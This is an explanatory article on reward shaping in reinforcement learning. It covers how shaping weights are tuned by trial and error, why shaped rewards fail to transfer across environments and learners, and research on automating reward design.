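# The cost of tuning reward shaping by hand, and attempts to automate reward design

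## What is reward shaping, and what in it has to be tuned?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and a designer decides what earns reward. The outcome the designer wants, such as a safe landing or a clean table, often happens so rarely early in training that the program hardly ever encounters it. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, say for getting closer to the landing pad or staying upright. Designers have to tune the size of each added reward, mostly by picking values, training the program, looking at the result and picking again. Values that suit one robot or simulated world often fail in the next, so the tuning starts over, which is why researchers have put a good deal of effort into automating it.

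### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns. It acts in an environment, which consists of the possible states, the actions available to the agent, and the rules for how actions change the state. At each time step, the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative), and enters a new state. Training produces a policy, which is the rule that picks an action in each state and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, such as one landing.

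The agent does not simply chase the next reward. Training pushes the policy toward a high return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. By a common rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, and the designer specifies the desired behavior only through the rewards.

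### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

A reward that matches the true goal exactly often gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, as Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). But such a reward can be hard to learn from. A learning algorithm typically starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, compares the results of its attempts, and shifts the policy toward the better ones. If every attempt scores 0, the algorithm has no better attempt to shift toward.

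Suppose exactly one sequence of left-or-right choices leads to the goal. With 5 choices, random play succeeds once in 32 attempts. With 14, it succeeds once in 16,384. DeepSea, a standard test environment, has this structure, and its depth is the number of choices. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports results for a learning algorithm called A2C, with 12,000 episodes per run. At depth 12, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and had a final success rate of 89%. At depth 14, it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero. Evidently, an algorithm has to find the reward often enough for it to have a lasting effect on the policy.

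Delayed rewards cause problems of their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, recommends that before blaming the algorithm, practitioners check whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether the reward arrives later than the effective horizon. If it arrives later than that, the agent may well reach the goal, but discounting will leave the reward with almost no effect on its early decisions. The tutorial also gives the example of a drone serving a crowd of network users. The drone would do better in the long run if it left the crowd for a while to recharge, but it may never learn to do so.

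How much a sparse reward hurts learning depends on the environment. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that in the standard valley, the agent reliably finds the exit even when it is rewarded only for reaching it. In an extended valley, finding the exit was the bottleneck until the experimenters penalized the agent 1 point for every step before the goal, which gave it some information at each step.

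### The weighted sum

Shaping applies the same remedy more deliberately. The designer keeps the task reward and adds terms that respond to progress. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, write the result in what is the usual form:

total reward = α × (r + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

The task reward is r. Each f is a shaping term, a quantity the program can compute at every step, and the w in front of it is its reward weight. The overall scale α multiplies everything. (Some authors use "shaping" more narrowly. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, keep the word for additions that leave the best policy unchanged. Plenty of the terms that people write by hand do not meet that condition, so the looser sense is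 closer to practice.)

LunarLander is a good place to see the formula at work. A small simulated spacecraft starts at the top of the screen and has to come down on a pad, by firing its main engine, one of two side engines, or nothing. Farama's *Lunar Lander* page, the official documentation, describes the state as eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the angular velocity, and one for each leg's contact with the ground. The episode ends with +100 for a safe landing or −100 for a crash. On the way down, the source file *lunar_lander.py* keeps a running score:

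S = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × (legs on the ground)

At every step the agent receives the change in S since the previous step, minus a small penalty for fuel. The lander starts about 1.4 distance units above the pad, so a complete descent earns roughly 140 points for distance alone, which is more than the landing bonus. Tilting by a tenth of a radian, about 6 degrees, loses 10 points, and touching down with one leg earns 10. An agent that has never landed therefore gets feedback from its first moments in the air.

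Interpreting a reward weight requires knowing the units of the quantity it multiplies. The three weights here are all 100, but the code rescales each quantity before applying the weight, and it rescales horizontal and vertical speed differently. Drifting sideways at one unit per second subtracts 20 points, while falling at the same speed subtracts about 13. That ratio comes from the shape of the game window.

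### Four things to choose

Someone writing a formula like this has to choose which terms to include, what functional form each takes, how heavily to weight each one, and how large to make the total.

The choice of reward terms depends partly on the designer's assumptions about how to do the task. LunarLander's designer judged that penalising tilt was enough, so the reward leaves out the rate of spin, although the agent can observe both.

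The functional form of a reward term is the formula that turns a raw measurement into points. LunarLander uses distance directly. Wipe, in which a simulated robot arm wipes dirt off a table with a sponge, converts the distance d between sponge and dirt using the curve 5 × (1 − tanh(5d)). The term gives 5 points when the sponge is on the dirt, about 2.7 at a distance of 0.1, and less than 0.1 at a distance of 0.5. Far from the dirt the curve is almost flat, so moving a little closer adds almost nothing to the reward. Somebody had to pick the inner 5, which sets how quickly the reward falls off with distance. Changing it to 1 would raise the reward at 0.5 to about 2.7 and extend the guidance much further out, but would make the slope gentler close to the dirt.

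Then come the weights themselves. Dierkes and colleagues, who used four environments for experiments on automatic tuning, list the defaults:

| Environment | Task | Weight on distance | Other default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | land quickly | 100 | speed 100, tilt 100, leg contact 10 |
| Ant | four-legged robot walks far | 1 | staying healthy 1, joint force 0.5 |
| Humanoid | two-legged robot walks far | 1.25 | staying healthy 5, joint force 0.1 |
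| Wipe | wipe dirt off a table | 5 | 5 inside the tanh, dirt wiped 50, table contact 0.01, excessive force 0.05, acceleration 0, hitting the arm's limits −10 |

The entries in the distance column aren't all comparable, because "distance" means the gap to the pad in LunarLander, the ground covered per step in Ant and Humanoid, and the gap between sponge and dirt in Wipe. Ant and Humanoid can be compared with each other, since both robots have to walk forward and their rewards use the same formula with the same three terms. A designer would say that only the body differs. Yet staying healthy, meaning still able to walk, has the same weight as covering ground in Ant and four times as much in Humanoid. The weight on the joint force penalty in Humanoid is a fifth of what it is in Ant.

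The overall scale α can change what the agent learns, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten, so the best policy stays the best. But Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and large rewards make that bonus too small by comparison to have much effect. Dierkes and colleagues describe SAC as particularly sensitive to reward scale because the scale affects how much the agent explores.

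### One number, two jobs

A shaped reward has to express what the designer wants and also make it learnable. Booth and colleagues call such a reward "overloaded". The two aims conflict. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 benchmark paper, describes one extreme as a reward that is easy to optimise but poorly matched to the designer's intent, and the other as a reward that matches the intent but is too sparse to learn from. The added terms should help learning without changing the objective, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the tension between these two requirements as the central one in the field.

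In actual reward code, it is hard to separate defining the goal from guiding the agent towards it. Farama's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the lander environment, splits the reward into four numbers: the ±100 at the end, the shaping, and the fuel penalties for the main and side engines. The code gives the +100 when the lander comes to rest, whether or not it is on the pad. Only the distance term, which is part of the shaping, makes landing on the pad better than landing next to it. Coming to rest halfway between the pad's centre and the edge of the screen loses the lander about 50 points. A designer who lowers the distance weight to help the agent learn something else also reduces the penalty for missing the pad, perhaps without noticing.

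Shaping can change which policy is best. Dierkes and colleagues found that the default reward in the Wipe task can be higher for keeping the sponge on a half-clean table until time runs out than for cleaning the table quickly.

### The reward design problem

Because the reward does two jobs, the designer needs a separate measure of whether training worked, called the task score. Dierkes and colleagues use landing time for LunarLander, distance travelled for the two walking robots, and dirt removed for Wipe. The learning algorithm is trained only on the shaped reward, not on these scores. Farama's documentation, by contrast, defines an episode of LunarLander as solved at 200 points of the shaped reward. That works as long as the reward's weights stay fixed, since changing them also changes what the 200 points measure.

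With the two separated, it is possible to state exactly what the designer is looking for. The definition that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, adopt comes down to this:

R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises F(A_M(R))

M is the environment without its reward, and 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration. A_M is the learning algorithm running in that environment, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy. F gives the policy's expected task score over episodes. *MLREF* (2026) states the problem the same way, and both papers call F the fitness function.

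The designer chooses a reward, but F applies to policies. A_M, the entire training process, turns the reward into a policy, and no known formula predicts the outcome from the text of the reward function in any realistic task. A_M also includes the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training), so R* is the best reward for one particular learner in one particular environment.

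### Once around the outer loop

In practice, people propose a reward, train a policy under it, evaluate the policy, revise the reward, and repeat. This cycle is the outer loop, because training has its own loop in which the agent acts and the policy changes. Researchers also call the outer loop "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

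Suppose a designer wants LunarLander to land faster, so she halves the weight of the speed penalty from 100 to 50 and trains a policy from scratch. Dierkes and colleagues train their baseline for PPO, another common learning algorithm, for a million steps. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is about five and a half hours of flying, though a computer gets through it much faster. She then lets the trained policy fly a batch of episodes, times the landings and watches a few. If the craft now comes down quickly but often hits the ground too hard, she could raise the speed weight to 75, or leave it at 50 and penalise speed only near the ground, which would change the reward's functional form. Either way, she has to train again to see how the new reward turns out, because the policy she has just trained learned under the old one.

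Reading the reward function carefully does not solve this problem. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. All eight passed the checks for valid code, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps with the same algorithm. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

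A single training run may not be enough to judge a reward, because training is partly random and the same reward can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Dierkes and colleagues trained three policies for every candidate and averaged the scores. At three runs per candidate, trying every combination of ten values for each of LunarLander's four weights would take 30,000 training runs. That search would still leave the original terms and their functional forms unchanged.

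## Why does a shaping term that works in one environment fail in another?

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. To help the agent find the goal, the designer adds a shaping term that gives 0.1 points for every step the agent spends right beside it. This works in an environment that cuts episodes off after 50 steps. An agent moving at random collects a few tenths of a point near the goal, learns to go there, and eventually reaches it. Standing beside the goal for the whole episode would earn at most 50 × 0.1 = 5 points, which is less than the 10 points for reaching it.

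Now the designer moves the same reward to an environment with a limit of 200 steps. Standing beside the goal can earn 20 points, while finishing still earns 10, so the agent does best to walk up to the goal and wait there until time runs out. This assumes the agent can't see the clock and either finishes at once or never does. An agent that could see the clock would collect both rewards by waiting until the last step to finish. To make finishing the better choice again, the designer has to cut the shaping term's weight below 0.05. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the weight has to be below 0.01, which may be too small to guide the agent.

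The discount factor matters too. This is what loitering is worth at the moment the agent arrives, against 10 points for finishing:

| Episode limit | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 200 steps | 20 | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 100 | 63.2 | 10.0 |

At γ = 0.99, loitering never yields a higher return than finishing, because the discounted sum of 0.1 per step cannot exceed 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10. If a designer tunes the term at γ = 0.99 and later raises γ to 0.999, perhaps because a new task depends on more distant rewards, loitering becomes a problem in the 200-step environment even though the reward hasn't changed.

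A shaping term can also fail when distances, units or time steps change. On a bigger table, where the sponge might start 1 metre from the dirt, the tanh curve in Wipe gives about 0.0005 points, too little to guide learning. If another simulator reports distances in centimetres instead of metres, the same curve gives less than 0.1 points anywhere beyond half a centimetre. A four-second episode has 200 steps in a simulator that runs at 50 steps per second and 40 in one that runs at 10, so a bonus of 0.1 per step is worth up to 20 points in the first and 4 in the second.

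### Loitering in practice

*PPO vs. SAC* (2026) describes a case of loitering in a two-armed space robot that has to latch both arms. With the same shaped reward, SAC reached a success rate of 84% and PPO only 10%. The robot received reward for loitering at every step, and the paper concludes that loitering had become a high-return alternative to finishing the job. The researchers then switched to a reward function that gave nothing for loitering, much as LunarLander's shaping rewards getting closer to the pad but not hovering near it. Success fell for both algorithms, to 54% for SAC and 0% for PPO.

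So the reward that encouraged loitering had apparently also been helping the robot learn. It can't be the whole reason PPO failed, because PPO still failed when that reward was removed, and also when it was given the same discount factor as SAC. The paper also points to how rarely PPO's training episodes contained a successful latch, which left the algorithm little to learn from.

The arithmetic above is about which policy is best, but a change of reward can also affect whether an algorithm finds that policy, even when the best policy stays the same. In a task that never ends, adding 100 to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested such offsets on simulated robots with four common algorithms, including PPO and SAC. A large offset led to "catastrophic failure"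 for almost every combination of task and algorithm. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 without changing the rewards also made performance much worse overall.

### Ranking 5,196 rewards in Hungry Thirsty

Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty to measure how much the quality of a reward depends on the learner. The grid has 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it stops hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks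 back.

A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The task score, written as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants to encourage drinking could raise the second number or lower the first.

The researchers chose each of the four numbers from a list of nine values between −1 and 1, discarded combinations that obviously reward the wrong thing, and kept 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one for 2,000 episodes using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state. They added up the task score over all of training, so a reward function's result depended on how quickly agents learned as well as how good their final policy was. They then repeated the experiment after changing the discount factor or the learning rate.

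Some rewards worked well at one discount factor (γ) and poorly at another. Under [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 well-fed steps per episode at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99. Under [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], they averaged about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 5 at γ = 0.5. Each figure comes from 1,000 repeat runs, so luck doesn't explain the differences.

The second reward may fail because it penalises a hungry agent slightly more when the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking therefore increases the penalty, and the agent makes up for this only when it reaches the food. At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, one point of reward received five steps later counts for only 0.03, too little to offset the added penalty.

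To find out how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of all reward pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

They also compared four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, which is related to Q-learning but uses a neural network instead of a table. Training a neural-network agent takes minutes, too long to repeat for thousands of rewards, so they compared the algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written by hand. The last column of the table converts tau into the approximate share of pairs in the same order, where 50% is what chance would give.

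| What changed | Rewards | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
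| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Knowing which of two rewards was better for DDQN did not help predict which was better for A2C. Reward rankings were most similar for PPO and A2C, perhaps because the two algorithms are closely related.

Some of this disorder must be noise. With only ten agents per reward, two rewards of similar quality can easily swap ranks by luck. The comparison doesn't include a tau for two repeats under identical settings, which would show how much luck contributes. Luck also inflates the extreme cases. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] at first gave a total of 232,055 well-fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was much smaller but still large.

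The few rewards that carried over were simple. The best reward at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], ignores thirst and amounts to the task score, rescaled and shifted. In the appendix by Booth and colleagues, which reports 1,000 repeats per reward, it did as well at γ = 0.5 as the reward originally ranked best there, and better at γ = 0.8 than the one ranked best there. Those original rankings came from only ten runs. With the higher learning rate, though, it produced about 27 well-fed steps per episode, against 38 for the best reward in that setting. PPO and A2C, the only pair of algorithms that shared a best reward, did best with the task score itself.

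### Thirty people, one hour each

The 107 handwritten rewards came from a study in which Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, train agents and look at the results. The designers of the ten best agents won a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller grid.

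Food and water appear in random corners, and the researchers had asked for a reward that works wherever the food and water are. To test this, they computed the best policy under each submitted reward without a learning algorithm and compared its task score with the best achievable. With food and water in adjacent corners and close together, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, 14 (47%) passed.

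The reward of a participant known as P23 shows how distance alone can break a reward. It was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and collects 0.5 per step for as long as it likes. Whether leaving is worthwhile depends on the length of the walk. On the 4 × 4 grid, the food is 3 steps away in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. Thirst takes about ten steps to return, so a successful trip comes to roughly this:

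| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walking there, at 0.5 per step | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Eating for about 10 steps, at 1 per step | 10 | 10 |
| Walking back thirsty, at −0.05 per step | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Total | 11.35 in 16 steps | 14.05 in 28 steps |
| Average per step | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The agent earns more by going to eat than by staying at the water when the food is nearby, even though thirst occasionally cuts a trip short. If the food is far away, a successful trip earns no more than staying, and most trips fail. The chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and an agent that gets thirsty on the way has to go back without eating. The best policy is then to stay at the water and never eat.

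P23 remarked during the session that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet the submitted reward still had this flaw.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants designed rewards by judging how good each state is and giving it a mark. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. P25 also thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. These numbers look reasonable as marks, but the agent adds them up over 200 steps and can keep collecting a positive mark by staying in one state. Under P25's rewards, the best policy is to drink forever. Only 30% of participants said anything about how rewards accumulate. The researchers consider this habit of marking states the main reason for the invalid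 rewards, and it helps explain why such rewards fail in other environments. A mark for a single state doesn't account for how long the agent can stay there or how far it is from a better state, and both change from one environment to the next.

### Overfit rewards

Participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards before settling on one. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether the chosen reward suited only the algorithm and settings the participant was using. They call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, hyperparameters and environments. The term comes from statistics, where an overfit model fits its training data too closely.

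To test whether participants had overfit their rewards, the study retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. A participant counted as having overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward produced at least 20,000 more well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes than the submitted one. By that measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfit. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

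That measure is rather generous, because the threshold is only 4 steps per episode out of 200, and losing with one algorithm out of three is enough. Booth and colleagues' appendix includes a stricter version that averages over the three algorithms first, and 11 of 24 participants (46%) met it. By either measure, a good share of people with relevant training had a reward that worked better overall but chose a different one.

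A survey in the same paper suggests how this happens in practice. Of 24 practitioners from universities and corporate research groups, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error. When training stalled at a disappointing level, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters (respondents could choose both), so the reward and the learner end up adjusted to each other. Fifteen had used someone else's reward as a starting point, so they inherited numbers tuned to a different learner.

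Overfit rewards can also make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then runs another algorithm on the same reward, the other may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend specifying two rewards, a fixed one that defines the task and another that the designer treats as a hyperparameter of the learning algorithm.

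The paper acknowledges that it tested only one small gridworld with a known task score, which many real tasks lack. The agents could also have learned from [0, 0, 1, 1] without any shaping, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards. The study is therefore good evidence about people's habits but weaker evidence about tasks that need shaping, where the plain rewards that carried over best in Hungry Thirsty may not be an option.

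### The best reward depends on the agent

Booth and colleagues took Hungry Thirsty from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, the 2009 paper, defines an optimal reward for one particular learner, as the reward design problem does with R*, but it averages the task score over a range of environments and over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. Because the agent's learning algorithm, memory and lifespan all affect that score, changing any of them can change which reward is best, even if the task and the environments stay the same.

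In Singh and colleagues' version of Hungry Thirsty, the agent lives one continuous life of 75,000 steps, with no episodes. They tried 3,240 rewards, and the best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], under which a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. Performance peaked sharply around that penalty. Every reward that beat the best reward ignoring thirst penalised thirst, but when the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they didn't eat enough. In later experiments by Booth and colleagues, with 200-step episodes, the best reward at γ = 0.99 had no thirst penalty. The best reward thus differed between the two studies even though the environment was the same, but the comparison isn't clean because the searches also used different lists of values and different learning settings.

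Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how far ahead an agent plans. Their agent is a bird looking for worms in a 3 × 3 grid of dead-end corridors. Each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird chooses its actions by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and in this grid it never needs to look further than 8 steps. For each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the bird hasn't taken recently in its current location.

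With a planning depth of 8 or more, no added term could improve on the reward for eating. At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. At depths in between, the bonus helped a lot, because a bird that can't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm needs some other reward to keep it searching. In some cases, the right bonus helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

Then they gave the bird unlimited planning but let it see the worm only when standing on it. Rewarded only for eating, the bird caught almost nothing, while a bird moving at random caught about 6 worms per 1,000 steps. It got stuck because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. With the best mix, which put nearly seven times as much weight on the bonus as on eating, it caught about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. So in the same task and corridors, the best weight on the bonus ranges from zero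 to most of the reward, depending on what the bird can see and how far ahead it can plan.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would need only the task score as its reward. Such an agent would work out for itself that drinking leads to eating, or that unvisited corridors are worth exploring, so extra rewards for drinking or exploring would be unnecessary at best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues list the conditions for being without limits in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*: enough time to learn, an environment that doesn't change, an algorithm that reliably reaches the best policy, and a sufficient view of the situation. Real agents lack at least one of these. On this view, a shaping term compensates for a specific weakness in one agent, and there is no reason for it to suit an agent with other weaknesses.

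The same view implies that a term should still work in a new environment if the same weakness appears there. Sorg and colleagues tested a small example with two grids, one with a dark room where the bird lost track of its position and one with a strong fan that its model of the world couldn't represent. In both, the best reward included a penalty for going where the bird's own predictions had been failing. The weights found in one grid worked almost as well in the other, and so did a rounded version of them. The penalty depends on the bird's prediction errors, whatever causes them, so the same term could be used in both grids.

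### Recent tests of transfer

Newer experiments on whether rewards carry over between problems give mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) tested programs that learn which kind of change to try next when improving a delivery route or a travelling salesman's tour. Two simple learning methods did at least as well with one reward as with the other on both problems. Neither reward was clearly better for PPO or DDQN. On the delivery problem, DDQN was competitive with the reward meant to encourage rapid improvement, but was the worst method with the other.

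The paper also found PPO less sensitive to the choice of reward than DDQN. Its explanation is that DDQN picks its actions directly from its estimates of future reward, so a change in the reward directly affects its actions, while PPO uses such estimates only to guide training. If that is right, some algorithms should work better than others with a borrowed reward, though PPO's sensitivity to the space robot's reward suggests that this is not reliable.

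In one fairly clear success, *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) took a reward that a program had learned for LunarLander in still air and used it to train a new policy that flew well in wind. Wind changes how the craft responds to its engines, but the pad, the distances and what counts as a good landing stay the same, so this is a milder change than a longer episode or a different body.

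Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a stricter test and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before starting the search. A search program looked for rewards that helped PPO on two small grid puzzles with keys and doors. It built these rewards from reward terms for four general events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. Metoyer then tested the winning reward on a third puzzle that the search had never used, with 20 training runs per reward.

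The searched reward partly transferred to the new puzzle. Averaged over training, the success rate was 46%, against 0.4% with no shaping, but only 4 of the 20 runs ended with the agent solving the puzzle reliably. All 20 did with an older handwritten reward, which on this puzzle rewarded exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door. On one of the two original puzzles, where the handwritten reward rewarded picking up any object and opening any door, 1 run in 20 succeeded with it, compared with 8 with the searched reward.

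Metoyer guesses that the number of doors explains the failure. The searched reward rewards the agent for only the first door of each episode, which suits a puzzle with one door. The new puzzle has several, so the agent may collect its reward at an unimportant door and have no further incentive to open the locked one. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the problem is similar to P23's, but with a count of doors in place of a distance.

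A second reward, the best found by a random search, was statistically indistinguishable from the first on the original puzzles. On the new puzzle it did clearly worse, with an average success rate of 30%. Results on the original puzzles hadn't shown which reward would transfer better.

The last test changed the available actions. The searched reward function tracks four internal "needs" and gives the agent points for reducing them. In one of the puzzles the search had used, Metoyer added an action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The agent could collect at most 0.64 points per episode this way and could still solve the puzzle afterwards for more, so the best policy still solved it. But the average success rate fell from 83% to 14%, about half of what PPO had achieved on that puzzle without shaping.

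## How much does tuning rewards by hand cost?

When a reward fails in a new environment, someone has to work out why, change it and train again, which takes people's time and compute. Two other problems are easier to overlook. The trained policy may do something wrong that nobody notices, and research results become hard to compare when papers use different rewards. Few studies measure any of this in hours or money, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, small experiments with volunteers, and remarks in papers about large projects.

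Trial and error seems to be the usual way to design rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the authors, who explained how they had arrived at their reward for eight publications. All eight had used trial and error. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of practitioners also reported working this way, but neither source records how long it took.

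### Fixing one environment and breaking another

Tuning is especially awkward when one reward has to work in several environments. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup past a vase and a person. In the first room, the arm passes too close to the vase, so the designer raises the weight on keeping away from the vase. In the second room, the arm now stays so far from the vase that it passes close to the person's head. The designer raises the weight on keeping away from the head, and then has to recheck the first room.

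Suppose only the ratio of the vase weight to the head weight matters, and the arm behaves well at ratios from 0.5 to 2 in the first room and from 1.5 to 6 in the second. It is easy to find a ratio that works in one room, but a ratio that works in both has to be between 1.5 and 2, and a third room could narrow that range further.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) comes closest to measuring this cost directly. In its first study, 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, tuned a robot's reward for five gridworlds with different mixes of terrain. They saw the path the robot was supposed to take in each grid and moved sliders that set the reward weights until the robot took it. Everyone did this both the usual way, with a single set of weights for all five grids, and by tuning each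 grid separately and letting a program merge the five rewards into one. In a second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm, using four weights that governed its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

On average across the two studies, tuning each environment separately took 51.4% less time than tuning them all together. The merged rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in environments that the participants hadn't seen. Regret is the gap between what the robot earns under the true reward and the most it could have earned. People also found the separate method much easier. In the gridworld study, its average rating for ease of use was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for tuning all the environments together.

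These percentages are not an estimate of an engineer's hours. The participants weren't engineers, and they knew exactly which path was right, whereas a designer often has to decide that along the way. They also didn't have to train anything, because a planning program calculated the robot's path directly from the weights. In reinforcement learning, checking a new slider setting would take at least one policy-training run per environment, so going back and forth would take far longer.

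### Merging the separate rewards

Averaging the rewards wouldn't work. In the vase example, the designer might settle on a ratio of 1 in the first room and 4 in the second. The average is 2.5, which fails in the first room.

Ratner and colleagues instead treat each reward as evidence about a single true reward, which the designer has in mind but can't write down exactly. The designer chose a ratio of 1 in the first room, but any ratio from 0.5 to 2 would have given a good path, so the choice suggests only that the true ratio is in that range. Likewise, the choice of 4 in the second room suggests a true ratio between 1.5 and 6. The two ranges overlap from 1.5 to 2, and ratios in the overlap work in both rooms, although neither 1 nor 4 does.

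The idea comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. In the version for several environments, the probability that w is the true set of weights is:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Here w̃ᵢ is the set of weights that the designer chose for environment Mᵢ, and P(w) is the probability of w before seeing any of those choices. Each of the other factors comes from a simple model of the designer:

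P(w̃ᵢ | w, Mᵢ) = exp(β × R(ξᵢ; w)) / Z(w)

ξᵢ is the path the robot takes in Mᵢ under the designer's weights, and R(ξᵢ; w) is what that path would earn if w were the true weights. The model thus assumes that designers usually pick weights that lead to good behaviour, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have picked, so what counts is how good the path is compared with the alternatives. The robot then plans with the average of w under the resulting distribution.

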